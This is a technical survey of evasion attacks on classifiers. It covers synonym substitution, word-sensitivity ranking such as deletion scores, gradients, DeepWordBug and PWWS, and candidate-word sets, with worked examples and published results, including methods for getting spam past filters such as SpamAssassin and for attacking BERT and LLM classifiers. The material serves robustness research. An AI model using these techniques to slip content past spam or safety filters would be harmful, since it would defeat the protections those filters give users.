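# Heuristic evasion attacks on text and image classifiers: synonym substitution and pixel-sensitivity search

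## Evasion attacks on inputs made of discrete choices

An evasion attack changes the input to an already trained classifier so that the classifier gives the wrong label. For example, a spammer might reword an advertisement until a mail filter lets it through, or a researcher might recolour three pixels in a photograph of a dog until an image classifier labels it "cat". One family of these attacks changes only a few words of a text or pixels of an image, and chooses the changes using heuristics such as synonym lists, grammar checks, and estimates of which pixels affect the output most.

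A classifier gives each possible label a score, usually a probability, and outputs the label with the highest score. For example, a film-review classifier might score a review 0.80 for "favourable" and 0.20 for "unfavourable". If swapping two words for synonyms changes the scores to 0.45 and 0.55, the label flips, although a human reader would still consider the review favourable. In *URET*, Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) distinguish untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do, from targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong label, a distinction that disappears when there are only two labels.

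How the attacker can search depends on what they can see. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients (how fast each score changes as each number inside the model changes). In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and how much the outputs reveal varies. *AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who receives both the label and the classifier's confidence. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) allows only the label, so the attacker cannot distinguish a change that brings a message almost to the threshold from one that does nothing.

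### The formal problem

A categorical input is made of features that each take one of a finite set of values. In a sentence, for example, the features are the word positions, and the value at each position is a word. Let the input be $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. For each position $i$, the attacker has a set $C_i$ of candidate replacements, such as synonyms of the original word. An altered input $x'$ keeps most of the original values and takes a value from $C_i$ at each changed position $i$. The attack budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest number of positions the attacker may change.

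Let $f_k(x')$ be the classifier's score for label $k$, and $k^*$ the right label. The confidence gap is the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the right one:

$$m(x') = \max_{k \neq k^*} f_k(x') - f_{k^*}(x')$$

The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{x'} \; m(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad x'_i \in \{x_i\} \cup C_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad |\{i : x'_i \neq x_i\}| \le \varepsilon$$

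The attack succeeds when the gap is above zero. In the film review, the gap was 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 before the swaps and 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 after them. An attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which it finds a misclassified version.

This is close to how Orsini and colleagues set the problem up, except that their equation counts an exact tie as a success. They also allow insertions and deletions, which fit the same scheme if "no word" is one of the permitted values. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) instead defines the attack as maximising the score of a wrong label by itself. This is equivalent to maximising the gap between the wrong and right labels' scores when there are only two labels and their scores add up to one. With three labels, the gap is the better measure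 of success, because a wrong label at 0.45 is still behind a right one at 0.50, while a wrong label at only 0.40 is ahead if the right one has dropped to 0.35.

Some published attacks have no $\varepsilon$. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), a review of attacks on text classifiers, describes synonym attacks as search algorithms that choose which words to replace with which synonyms, and notes that only some of them limit the number of words replaced. An attack that may rewrite most of a sentence can succeed more easily than one limited to four words, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

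### Counting the search space

Suppose a sentence has 20 words, each word has 5 synonyms, and the attacker may change at most 4 words. To change exactly $k$ words, the attacker picks $k$ of the 20 positions and then one of 5 synonyms at each, so the number of possible texts is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{20}{k} 5^k = 1 + 100 + 4{,}750 + 142{,}500 + 3{,}028{,}125 = 3{,}175{,}476$$

counting the original. About 95% of them have the full four changes, so nearly all the work lies at the edge of the budget. One more permitted change brings the total to 51.6 million.

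At a thousand queries a second, an attacker could try all three million or so texts in 53 minutes and would then know for certain whether the attack can succeed on that sentence. But a test of a classifier uses many sentences, and a thousand of this size would take about 37 days. For a 200-word review with the same 5 synonyms per word and up to 4 changes, the count rises to roughly 40.6 billion. An attacker using somebody else's service also faces a query limit, a cap on how many times the classifier may be run. The query limit is separate from the attack budget, so an attack can use 50,000 queries to find a single word to change.

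The problem is NP-hard, and no known method avoids this growth in general, so practical attacks search only a small part of the space, which may not contain the answer.

### Why a gradient step does not produce a word

Attacks on images commonly avoid this counting by using gradients. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the image and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. Changing a pixel's intensity from 120 to 121, for example, still produces a valid image.

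An attack can't change a word by a small amount. A vocabulary may give "dull" the number 4,017, but word 4,018 is just the next entry in the list and may be unrelated in meaning. Bao and colleagues note that category values in general are mutually exclusive and have no intrinsic order, so gradients can't be applied to them directly.

Neural networks turn each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a white-box attacker can compute a gradient with respect to that embedding. The difficulty is converting the altered embedding back into a word. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, with "dull" at (1.0, 0.0) and its synonym "boring" at (0.2, 1.1), and the gradient at "dull" points straight up. A step of length 0.3 lands on (1.0, 0.3), which is not the embedding of any word. The nearest word is still "dull", so rounding to the nearest word undoes the attack. A step of length 1.2 lands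 nearer to "boring", but this is far from the point where the gradient described the classifier well, and "boring" is also well to the left of where the step was aimed.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) describe two difficulties in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*. Synonyms can have embeddings that are far apart, and the gradient approximates the classifier only close to the original embedding, so a single word swap may already fall outside that area. Eykholt and colleagues give malware detection as an example where no gradient reaches the input at all, because a program first extracts features such as file length and imported libraries from a binary file, and gradients can't pass back through that step.

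An attacker can still use gradients to choose which words to try, but can't turn a raw gradient step directly into a new sentence. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) converts the discrete search into a continuous problem that gradients can solve. The difficulty of applying gradients to discrete inputs may partly explain why work on categorical inputs has lagged. *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) still described research on robustness as predominantly about continuous inputs.

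### Where pixels fit

Pixel intensities are ordered numbers, not categories, so 121 lies between 120 and 122. The usual image attack exploits this ordering by changing all the pixels at once by amounts too small to see.

Pixel attacks belong with word attacks when the budget limits how many pixels may change but not how much each one may change. The attacker must then choose a subset of pixels, just as a word attacker chooses a subset of words. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels and about 45.5 billion different sets of four, not counting the choice of new colours. Because pixel intensities are ordered, choosing a new value is easier than finding a synonym, but the ordering doesn't help much in choosing which pixels to change.

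Attackers therefore shorten the search on text by narrowing the candidate sets, for instance with a thesaurus, and on images by narrowing the positions to search. Orsini and colleagues describe earlier image attacks as restricting the search to the areas that contain sensitive content.

### From spam filters to neural networks

The synonym attack is older than the neural classifiers that made it well known. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied naive Bayes spam filters. Such a filter weights each word by the logarithm of how much more likely it is to appear in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if the sum of the weights passes a threshold. In one of their scenarios, each word position was a feature, and a spammer with complete knowledge of the filter could make up to 20 replacements per message, drawn from WordNet, a lexical database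 that groups words by meaning.

When wrongly blocking a legitimate message was penalized ten times as heavily as letting a spam message through, the filter missed 94 of the collection's 481 spam messages before the attack and 408 after it. About 81% of the spam that the filter had been catching now got past. A modified filter that anticipated the substitutions missed 164. These figures assume that replacements chosen using WordNet preserve the message, which favors the attacker.

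Lowd and Meek objected that real attackers rarely have perfect knowledge of the filter, and assumed a spammer who could only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. Their method adds and removes words but doesn't substitute synonyms. For filters that add up word weights, they proved that it finds a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. In their experiments, more than half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum. But the method needed many test messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words and a naive Bayes filter, the median run took 261,000 of them to find a disguise of 23 changes.

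In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how sending more test messages reduces the number of words a spammer must add to get past a filter. The attack only appends words typical of legitimate mail. A spammer who chose these words from public word-frequency lists and sent no test messages needed to add 112 of them to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter. About 3,000 test messages reduced that to 59 words, and about 62,000 reduced it to 29. Adding random dictionary words was worse than adding none, because so much spam already contained random words.

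All of this depends on the filter's score being a sum of word weights, so that the effect of replacing one word doesn't depend on the other replacements. If every replacement counts equally toward the attacker's limit, a spammer who knows the weights can find the best synonym at each position, sort the positions by gain, and work down the list. No other set of replacements of the same size will do better. Instead of checking the three million texts counted above, the spammer would need only 100 comparisons and a sort.

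Researchers had begun to attack neural networks that classify images by 2013 and ones that classify text by 2016. In these networks, the effect of changing one part of the input can depend on the rest. For example, the effect of changing "good" can depend on whether "not" comes before it. An attacker can still rank the words separately and change the top four, and this often works, but it is not guaranteed to find the best four changes.

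### What "domain-specific heuristic" means

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens a search without guaranteeing its success. It is domain-specific if it draws on knowledge of one kind of data. For example, heuristics that use a thesaurus or a grammar check apply to text but not to network logs or photographs.

The use of "heuristic" as a label for a whole class of attacks comes mostly from later authors contrasting earlier work with their own. Wang and colleagues describe earlier text attacks as following heuristic rules, using synonyms defined by hand or found through embeddings, with no guarantee of success. Bao and colleagues divide the field into domain-specific and domain-agnostic methods, and say that the success of domain-specific methods within the budget may vary drastically between inputs. Orsini and colleagues make the same distinction. The three papers share three authors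 (Yufei Han, Hongyan Bao and Xiangliang Zhang), and each proposes a search method with a mathematical guarantee, so they are closer to one group's account of the field than to three independent assessments.

The complaint is reasonable for the systems that concern Orsini and colleagues, such as intrusion detectors. The rules for a plausible alteration differ from one installation to the next, and nobody can have written them yet for a previously unknown kind of attack, so a method that needs a thesaurus is no use there. For text, though, domain knowledge keeps the altered sentence readable, and Wang and colleagues say they leave readability for future work. Lowd and Meek recommended "domain-specific heuristics" as a way to improve on their own general algorithm.

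The boundary is also less firm than the labels suggest. Bao and colleagues cite the paper by Wang and colleagues in both of their groups. Eykholt and colleagues also use the heading "Domain Specific Attacks", but mainly discuss work on malware under it. The label also combines the use of domain knowledge with the lack of a guarantee, though an attack can have one without the other. Dalvi and colleagues used domain knowledge by taking their candidate sets from a thesaurus, but they could still compute the optimal successful set of replacements to any precision they liked because their classifier was a sum.

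## How an attack ranks the words a classifier relies on

An attacker who may change only four of a sentence's 20 words has to choose which four. Most attacks on neural text classifiers give every word a sensitivity score, which estimates how much the classifier's output changes when that word changes. They then try changing words in order, starting with the highest score.

### Removing one word at a time

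The simplest way to score a word is to delete it and run the classifier again. Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, define the contribution of a word this way. Let $F$ be the classifier, $s$ the text, $s^{\setminus w_k}$ the same text without the word $w_k$, and $p_F(y \mid s)$ the probability that $F$ gives to label $y$. The contribution of $w_k$ to the label $y_i$ is

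$$C_F(w_k, y_i) = \begin{cases} p_F(y_i \mid s) - p_F(y_i \mid s^{\setminus w_k}) & \text{if } F(s) = F(s^{\setminus w_k}) = y_i \\ p_F(y_i \mid s) + p_F(y_j \mid s^{\setminus w_k}) & \text{if } F(s) = y_i \text{ and } F(s^{\setminus w_k}) = y_j \end{cases}$$

If removing a word leaves the label unchanged, the word's score is the fall in that label's probability. If removing it flips the label to $y_j$, the score is the original label's probability plus the new label's probability. This sum always exceeds $p_F(y_i \mid s)$, while the fall in probability never does, so words whose removal flips the label rank above all others.

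A logistic classifier for film reviews adds up a weight for each word and converts the total $z$ into the probability that the review is favourable, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose a review contains "brilliant" (+2.0), "warm" (+1.0) and "slow" (−1.2), and its other words have zero weight. The total is 1.8 and the probability is 0.858.

| Word removed | New total | New probability of "favourable" | Score |
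|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.858 + 0.550 = 1.408 |
| warm | 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.858 − 0.690 = 0.168 |
| slow | 3.0 | 0.953 | about −0.09 |

Scoring a text this way takes one query for the original and one for each word, so a 200-word review takes 201 queries. The attacker needs the classifier's probabilities but not its parameters. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) applies the method to large language models by prompting the model to output a confidence level, deleting words one at a time, and ranking them by how much each deletion changes that level.

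The score also depends on what the attacker puts in place of the word. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) replace one word at a time with a run of spaces of the same length, because some classifiers are sensitive to the layout of a text. A 70-word description of a television series required 70 altered copies. Blanking out "television" lowered the classifier's confidence in the label "Film" from 95.5% to 53.3%. Blanking out "British" lowered it to 68.6%, while deleting that word lowered it to 60.5%.

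*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) replaces each word with a mask token and measures the change in the logit, the raw score before the classifier converts it to a probability. In the film review, those changes would be the word weights. The paper also tests LIME, which estimates each word's importance by running the classifier on many altered versions of the text and fitting a simple model to the results.

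### Estimating the scores with gradients

Samanta and Mehta considered removal too slow for texts of several paragraphs, and approximated it with

$$C_F(w_k, y_i) = -\nabla_{w_k} J(F, s, y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the right label and $J$ is the cost function used in training, which is high when the classifier gives the right label a low probability. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the words at once, but the attacker needs the model's parameters.

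In their experiments, the classifier took word counts as input. If the film-review classifier also takes counts, and $J$ is the negative logarithm of the right label's probability, each word's score is its weight times 1 − 0.858. This gives 0.284 for "brilliant", 0.142 for "warm" and −0.170 for "slow", which ranks the words in the same order as removing them does, but the sizes are less accurate. Removing "brilliant" lowers the log-probability by 0.645, over twice the estimate, because the gradient measures the slope at the original text and the slope gets steeper as the total falls.

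When a classifier takes embeddings as its input, each word has a list of gradients, and attacks often rank words by the overall size of these gradients, ignoring their sign. By size alone, "slow" would rank above "warm", which may be useful because replacing "slow" with "dreadful" could push the review towards "unfavourable". Removal scores rank "slow" last because deleting it only makes the review more favourable.

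Liang and colleagues use gradient size to find whole phrases. For a classifier that processes text character by character, they mark the 50 characters with the largest gradients in each training text. A word with at least three marked characters is "hot", and neighbouring hot words form a hot phrase. The most frequent hot phrases under a label are candidates for insertion, and the hot phrases in the text under attack are candidate places to make changes. For the label "Building", the most frequent phrase was "historic". Inserting it before a hot phrase in a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange changed the classifier's output from "Company" at 99.7% to "Building" at 88.6%.

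The black-box version finds phrases by blanking out words, and about 80% of the frequent phrases it found matched those from the gradient version. It took 107 hours to process all 14 labels, compared with 116 for the gradient version. Both versions use a set of training texts, and a person still has to write the final wording, which takes about 15 minutes per text.

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues use gradients to choose the replacement word. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries information from each step to the next. To compute its gradients, they unfold this loop and treat each step as a layer. The general technique of using gradients comes from an attack on images, where they help choose which pixels to change.

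For a given word, the attack computes the gradient of the current label's score with respect to each of the 128 numbers in the word's embedding, and keeps only the signs. A positive sign means lowering the number should reduce the score, and a negative sign means raising it should. The attack then searches a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose embedding differs from the original's in the desired direction on the most numbers. It makes the swap, runs the classifier, and moves on to another word if the label hasn't flipped.

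This flipped the network's label for all 2,000 reviews in the test, changing about 9 of 71 words on average. But the network had trained on these reviews and already classified them all correctly, while its accuracy on unseen reviews was 78%. The attack does nothing to preserve meaning, and one altered review begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". The published algorithm doesn't specify which word to change first, although Bao and colleagues later described the method as choosing the word whose change best matches the gradient.

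### DeepWordBug's black-box scores

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that scores words without gradients and then misspells the highest-ranked ones. With $F$ now standing for the classifier's prediction score, they define three basic scores for the word $x_i$ in a text of $n$ words:

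$$\begin{aligned} \text{Replace-1:} \quad & F(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_n) - F(x_1, \dots, \text{unknown}, \dots, x_n) \\ \text{Temporal head:} \quad & F(x_1, \dots, x_i) - F(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) \\ \text{Temporal tail:} \quad & F(x_i, \dots, x_n) - F(x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n) \end{aligned}$$

A classifier treats any word outside its dictionary as "unknown". For the word "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score compares "This is definitely my favorite" with "This is definitely my", and the tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". A fourth, combined score adds the head score to a multiple of the tail score. For a text of $n$ words, each of the three basic scores takes about $n$ queries, and the combined score takes about $2n$.

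Gao and colleagues tested the scores on eight datasets, allowing up to 30 character edits per text. The figures below are average drops in accuracy, as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Order of words or characters | Recurrent network reading words | Convolutional network reading characters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7% | 11% |
| Gradient | 16% | 22% |
| Temporal head | 44% | 11% |
| Temporal tail | 68% | 32% |
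| Combined | 64% | 30% |
| Replace-1 | 63% | 49% |

The head and tail scores were designed for networks that read in sequence, which probably explains why they do worse on the convolutional network.

The results for the word-reading network need some caution. Thirty edits can misspell 30 words, and the news items in one dataset average only 41 words. It's hard to see how misspelling that many random words could lower accuracy only from 90.5% to 89.3%, as the paper reports. For the same dataset, the paper gives the gradient result as a fall of 10%, but the accuracies beside it imply 46%. Using 46% would raise the gradient average from 16% to 21%, which is still far below Replace-1.

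Replace-1 suits this attack well because a misspelled word is usually outside the dictionary, so a word-level classifier treats it as "unknown". The score measures almost exactly the effect of the first misspelling. This doesn't hold for synonyms, which are usually in the dictionary and have their own weights.

### Why the top-ranked word may be the wrong one to replace

Suppose the only synonyms available for the film review are "superb" (+1.9) for "brilliant" and "mild" (−0.6) for "warm". Removal ranks "brilliant" first by a wide margin, but replacing it with "superb" lowers the probability of "favourable" only from 0.858 to 0.846. Replacing "warm" with "mild" instead lowers it to 0.550. A word's importance under removal therefore doesn't predict the effect of replacing it. Making both swaps leaves the probability at 0.525, so the attack fails, even though deleting "brilliant" alone would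 flip the label.

The order can also determine whether an attack succeeds. If the review had one more word, with weight −0.3 and no synonyms, its total would be 1.5. An attack that can change only one word would then succeed if it changed "warm", which lowers the total to −0.1, but fail if it changed "brilliant", which lowers it to 1.4.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, address this by testing the replacements before ranking the words. Their method, PWWS, first finds the best replacement in each word's candidate set $C_i$. With $y$ as the right label and $x_{i \to w}$ as the text with word $i$ replaced by $w$, the largest fall in probability is

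$$\Delta P_i^* = \max_{w \in C_i} \left[ P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{i \to w}) \right]$$

The method also computes a saliency $S_i$, the fall in probability when "unknown" replaces the word, which is the Replace-1 score again. The ranking score combines the two:

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

If "unknown" has zero weight in the film-review classifier, the saliencies are 0.408 for "brilliant", 0.168 for "warm" and −0.094 for "slow". If these three were the only words in the review, the fraction would turn the saliencies into 0.418, 0.329 and 0.253. "Brilliant" would then score 0.418 × 0.013 = 0.005 and "warm" would score 0.329 × 0.308 = 0.101. The review's other words add to the fraction's denominator, which shrinks both scores in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. PWWS therefore changes "warm" first. It skips "slow", which has no synonym.

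The exponentials considerably weaken the influence of saliency. "Brilliant" has 2.4 times the saliency of "warm" but only 1.3 times the weight in the final score. Since saliencies lie between −1 and 1, one word's weight is at most about 7.4 times another's, so the order depends mostly on each word's best replacement.

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with attacks that chose each replacement by the same rule but took the words in order of saliency alone or from left to right. PWWS lowered accuracy the most in all six combinations of classifier and dataset they tested. Saliency order lowered it more than left-to-right order in three combinations, less in two and equally in one. For a convolutional network classifying film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 10.0% with left-to-right order, 9.6% with saliency order and 5.5% with PWWS. PWWS replaced 3.8% of the words and saliency order replaced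 14.4%, or about 12 and 47 words in a review of average length.

The comparison may not have been entirely fair, because PWWS can also swap named entities such as people and places, while the paper describes the other attacks as taking their replacement words from WordNet. TextAttack, an open-source library of text attacks, omits these swaps from its version of PWWS because they require the full dataset and its true labels in advance.

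### How much the order matters in practice

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared different orders for replacing words, with the same candidate words and readability constraints. The results below are for 1,000 Yelp reviews classified by BERT, a neural language model. HowNet is a database that describes words by smaller units of meaning. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

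| Order | Success, WordNet | Queries, WordNet | Success, HowNet | Queries, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.9% | 118 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Gradient size | 53.7% | 94 | 77.6% | 189 |
| Deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 91.9% | 364 |
| "Unknown" | 55.3% | 232 | 92.3% | 344 |
| PWWS | 58.2% | 395 | 95.1% | 1,300 |

With WordNet synonyms, ranking by deletion was hardly better than a random order and took twice as many queries, but with HowNet it was about 20 points better. These attacks could change any number of words, so even a random order could eventually reach every word. The order would probably matter more with a limit of four words. The query count in the gradient row understates the computation required because it omits computing the gradient. *WADBERT* (2026), which tests attacks on a detector of malicious web requests, warns against comparing such counts directly with those of black-box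 attacks.

PWWS did better than deletion and "unknown" here with identical candidates, so its advantage doesn't depend on named entities. But it has to test every candidate for every word before making a change. For the 20-word sentence with 5 synonyms per word, this takes 121 queries, compared with 21 for ranking by removal. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024), switching attacks that used WordNet synonyms from deletion order to PWWS's weighted-saliency order raised the success rate from 89.3% to 90.3% and the average number of queries from 35 to 152.

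Yoo and colleagues questioned whether PWWS is worth using. They compared it with a full greedy search, which retests every available swap after each change. PWWS used more queries in 8 of 15 experiments, and the greedy search's success rate was 2.5% higher on average. When one swap is enough to flip the label, both methods test each candidate once, but PWWS also needs queries to compute saliency scores.

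## How the list of replacement words is built

An attack uses the ranking to choose which words to change, then picks each replacement from a candidate set. In the film-review example, the only synonym for "brilliant" was "superb", and the swap barely affected the classifier. If the set had also contained "adequate", a word with zero weight, swapping it in would have lowered the probability of "favourable" from 0.858 to 0.450 and flipped the label, but it would also have changed the reviewer's meaning. A larger set gives an attack more swaps that could flip the label, but also more that could change what the text means.

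### Synonyms for spam words

Dalvi and colleagues took replacement words from WordNet and assumed the message would keep its meaning. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues automated these substitutions in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007) and tested the results on working spam filters. They preferred substitution to adding innocent words because filters can detect blocks of added words.

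The program tries to replace words that are typical of spam. Let $s_w$ be the frequency of the word $w$ in a collection of spam and $h_w$ its frequency in legitimate mail. The word's spam probability is

$$P(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

A word that appears in 3% of spam messages and 1% of legitimate ones scores 0.75. The program looks for a synonym for every word that scores above a threshold, which was 0.6 or 0.8 in the experiments.

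A spammer can't look up these scores in the recipient's filter, so Karlberger and colleagues trained their own copy of SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, on about 18,000 spam messages and 12,000 legitimate ones. This works only if other people's filters have learned similar scores. For indirect evidence of this, they compared spam from different months of 2006 in three archives. On average, about 80 of the 100 most frequent words in one month were also in the top 100 for another month.

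To find synonyms, the program first determines whether a word such as "jump" is a noun or a verb in its sentence. It then looks the word up in WordNet, which sorts words into groups of synonyms. The noun "car" belongs to five groups, one of which contains "automobile" and another "elevator car". The program also retrieves more general terms, such as "motor vehicle". A second tool tries to identify the sense that fits the sentence, and if it fails, words from all the groups remain candidates. The program then picks the candidate with the lowest spam probability, or one at random so that copies of the same message differ.

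The researchers tested 100 spam messages after removing formatting and correcting deliberate misspellings. With the 0.6 threshold, the number of messages that got past the filter DSPAM rose from 25 to 53. For Gmail it rose from 15 to 23, and for SpamAssassin from 25 to 31. SpamAssassin also checks links against block lists, which synonyms don't affect. When a suspicious word had no suitable synonym, replacing letters with lookalikes, such as "a" with "@", got at most three more messages past any filter.

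At the same threshold, the program tried to replace 36 words per message and found an average of only 1.92 synonyms for each. It found none for 23% of the words, and brand names such as "Viagra" were a particular problem. Some synonyms were too rare or had the wrong sense, such as "locomote" for "go" and "nexus" for "link". In one advertisement, "weight loss results" became "weight passing results". The experiment measured only whether messages got through, not whether recipients could still understand them. Karlberger and colleagues suggested generating several versions of a message and having a person choose the ones that sound reasonable.

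### Samanta and Mehta's larger pool

Samanta and Mehta gave each word a pool of candidate replacements that included synonyms and typing errors that happen to be real words. For "good", the pool would include synonyms such as "nice" and "decent" and typing errors such as "god" and "goods". These errors are harder to notice than nonsense words, and a simple spell checker doesn't flag them.

The pool also contains genre keywords, whose association with a label depends on the type of film. Samanta and Mehta give the example of "hilarious", which is praise for a comedy but criticism of a horror film. Let $i$ be the label that the classifier gives a review, $j$ the opposite label and $k$ the film's genre. The method finds the set $\delta_j$ of words that are frequent in reviews with label $j$ and infrequent in the others, across all genres. It also finds $\delta_{i,k}$, the words that are typical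 of label $i$ within genre $k$. Words in both sets join the pool $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\mathcal{P} \leftarrow \mathcal{P} \cup \left( \delta_j \cap \delta_{i,k} \right)$$

For an unfavourable review of a horror film, "hilarious" qualifies if it is typical of favourable reviews in general but of unfavourable ones in horror. A reader who knows the genre may still see criticism, while a classifier that ignores genre is likely to count the word as praise. But both sets depend on word frequency, not meaning, and the formula doesn't include the original word, so a keyword may be unrelated to the word it replaces.

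The attack works through the words in order of their contribution to the current label, which the previous section defined. For each word:

1. If the word is an adverb with a "considerably high" contribution, the attack deletes it. The paper gives no number for this.
2. Otherwise, the attack finds the word in the pool that contributes least to the current label.
3. If the original word is an adjective and the chosen word is an adverb, the attack inserts the adverb before the adjective.
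4. In all other cases, the chosen word replaces the original. A genre keyword must have the same part of speech as the original word, or the attack takes the next best candidate.

The attack then runs the classifier again and stops if the label has changed. It has no stated limit on the number of changes, so in principle it could alter every word. The published loop also doesn't specify what happens when the words run out, although the attack clearly failed on some texts.

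Samanta and Mehta give an odd reason for inserting adverbs. They change "The movie was fair" to "The movie was extremely fair", which they interpret as a negative judgement, and call the result adversarial if the classifier gives little weight to "extremely". Their attack aims to preserve the meaning and runs until the label changes. This example instead changes the meaning and may leave the label as it was.

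They tested the attack on two convolutional networks. One classified IMDB reviews of action, comedy and drama films as positive or negative, and the other predicted the gender of Twitter users from their posts and profile descriptions. They then retrained the networks with altered versions of the training texts. They call Liang and colleagues' method TextFool.

| Attack | Accuracy, original texts | Accuracy, altered texts | Texts altered successfully | Retrained, original texts | Retrained, altered texts |
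|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, no genre keywords | 74.53% | 57.31% | 42.76% | 78.81% | 78.21% |
| IMDB, with genre keywords | 74.53% | 32.55% | 90.64% | 78.00% | 78.46% |
| IMDB, TextFool | 74.53% | 74.13% | 0.64% | 68.14% | 68.08% |
| Twitter | 63.43% | 50.10% | 58.53% | 61.68% | 60.07% |

With genre keywords, the attack successfully altered 90.64% of the reviews, but accuracy fell by only 42 points. This is probably because the loop starts from the classifier's label rather than the correct one, so it also attacks reviews that the classifier already gets wrong. With only two labels, flipping a wrong label makes it correct. If so, about 66 of every 100 reviews went from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. The attack success rate, which counts only correctly classified inputs, would then be about 89% with genre keywords and 40% without them. On Twitter it would be about 57%.

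Much of the success on film reviews came from words that aren't synonyms. More than half of the reviews that the full attack flipped did not flip when the pool contained only synonyms and typing errors. Even the 42.76% includes an unknown number of reviews that flipped because of typing errors. The average similarity between original and altered reviews, measured with the spaCy language-processing library, was 0.973 without genre keywords and 0.916 with them. The keywords also made the pool larger. Samanta and Mehta didn't test an equally large pool of other words, so some of the gain in success may come from having more words to try.

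The printed examples show how far some changes went. "This one is a real winner" became "this one is a real whiner", which reverses the verdict by adding an "h" and dropping an "n". "A sprawling, overambitious, plotless comedy" became "a sprawling overambitious plotless funny", and "charger broke" became "charger damage". The attack also deleted "interesting" from "an interesting 2 hours", although its rules allow it to delete only adverbs.

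Retraining almost completely closed the gap between original and altered texts, but the altered test texts appear to have been made against the original network. If so, the result doesn't show that the retrained network would resist a new attack. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) added 1,000 altered reviews to their own classifier's training set. The retrained model classified nearly all of those reviews correctly, but was no more robust on the test set.

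The TextFool figures are weak evidence about the method of Liang and colleagues. Samanta and Mehta wrote their own version and warn that it may not be exact, because they found the original paper's rules unclear. In the original method, a person also writes the final wording.

### Neighbours in embedding space

Word embeddings can supply candidate replacements for many words that a thesaurus lacks, because words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. But opposites also appear in similar contexts, such as "a good film" and "a bad film", so the nearest neighbours of "good" may include "bad".

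Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, filter these neighbours by tone. They start with adjectives that a gradient search has found to increase the classifier's error, and keep those that have the same positive or negative polarity as the original word and a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.45. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.) Their list for "good" has 21 words, including "great" and "nice" but also "easy", "free", "healthy" and "true". Their list for "additional" includes "extra" but also "few" and "total".

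A further check uses BERT to estimate how likely each candidate is in the sentence. Of four candidates for "additional" in "additional sound", only "extra" passed. The check doesn't test whether a candidate means the same as the original word, and one of the replacement rules that flipped labels changes "first" to "second".

Alzantot and colleagues adjust the embeddings with counter-fitting, which moves known synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. For each word, the attack finds the eight nearest neighbours and discards any beyond a fixed distance. A language model then ranks the rest by how well they fit the surrounding words, and the four best form the candidate set.

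The attack could change up to 20% of the words in a film review. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. The classifier's original accuracy was 90%, so it was a stronger target than Samanta and Mehta's. In one review, "terrible acting" became "horrific acting" and "kids" became "youngsters". Part of the success came from the search, a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates altered texts. A simpler greedy search with the same candidates succeeded on 52%.

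*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack that uses the same kind of embeddings but allows far more candidates. TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and keeps those with the same part of speech as the original word. It then rejects any replacement that makes the sentence too different from the original, as measured by a separate model.

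Jin and colleagues report a 99.7% success rate on IMDB reviews with 5.1% of words changed. The figures they give for Alzantot and colleagues match the published ones, which were measured on a different network and on reviews of at most 100 words. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the longer list.

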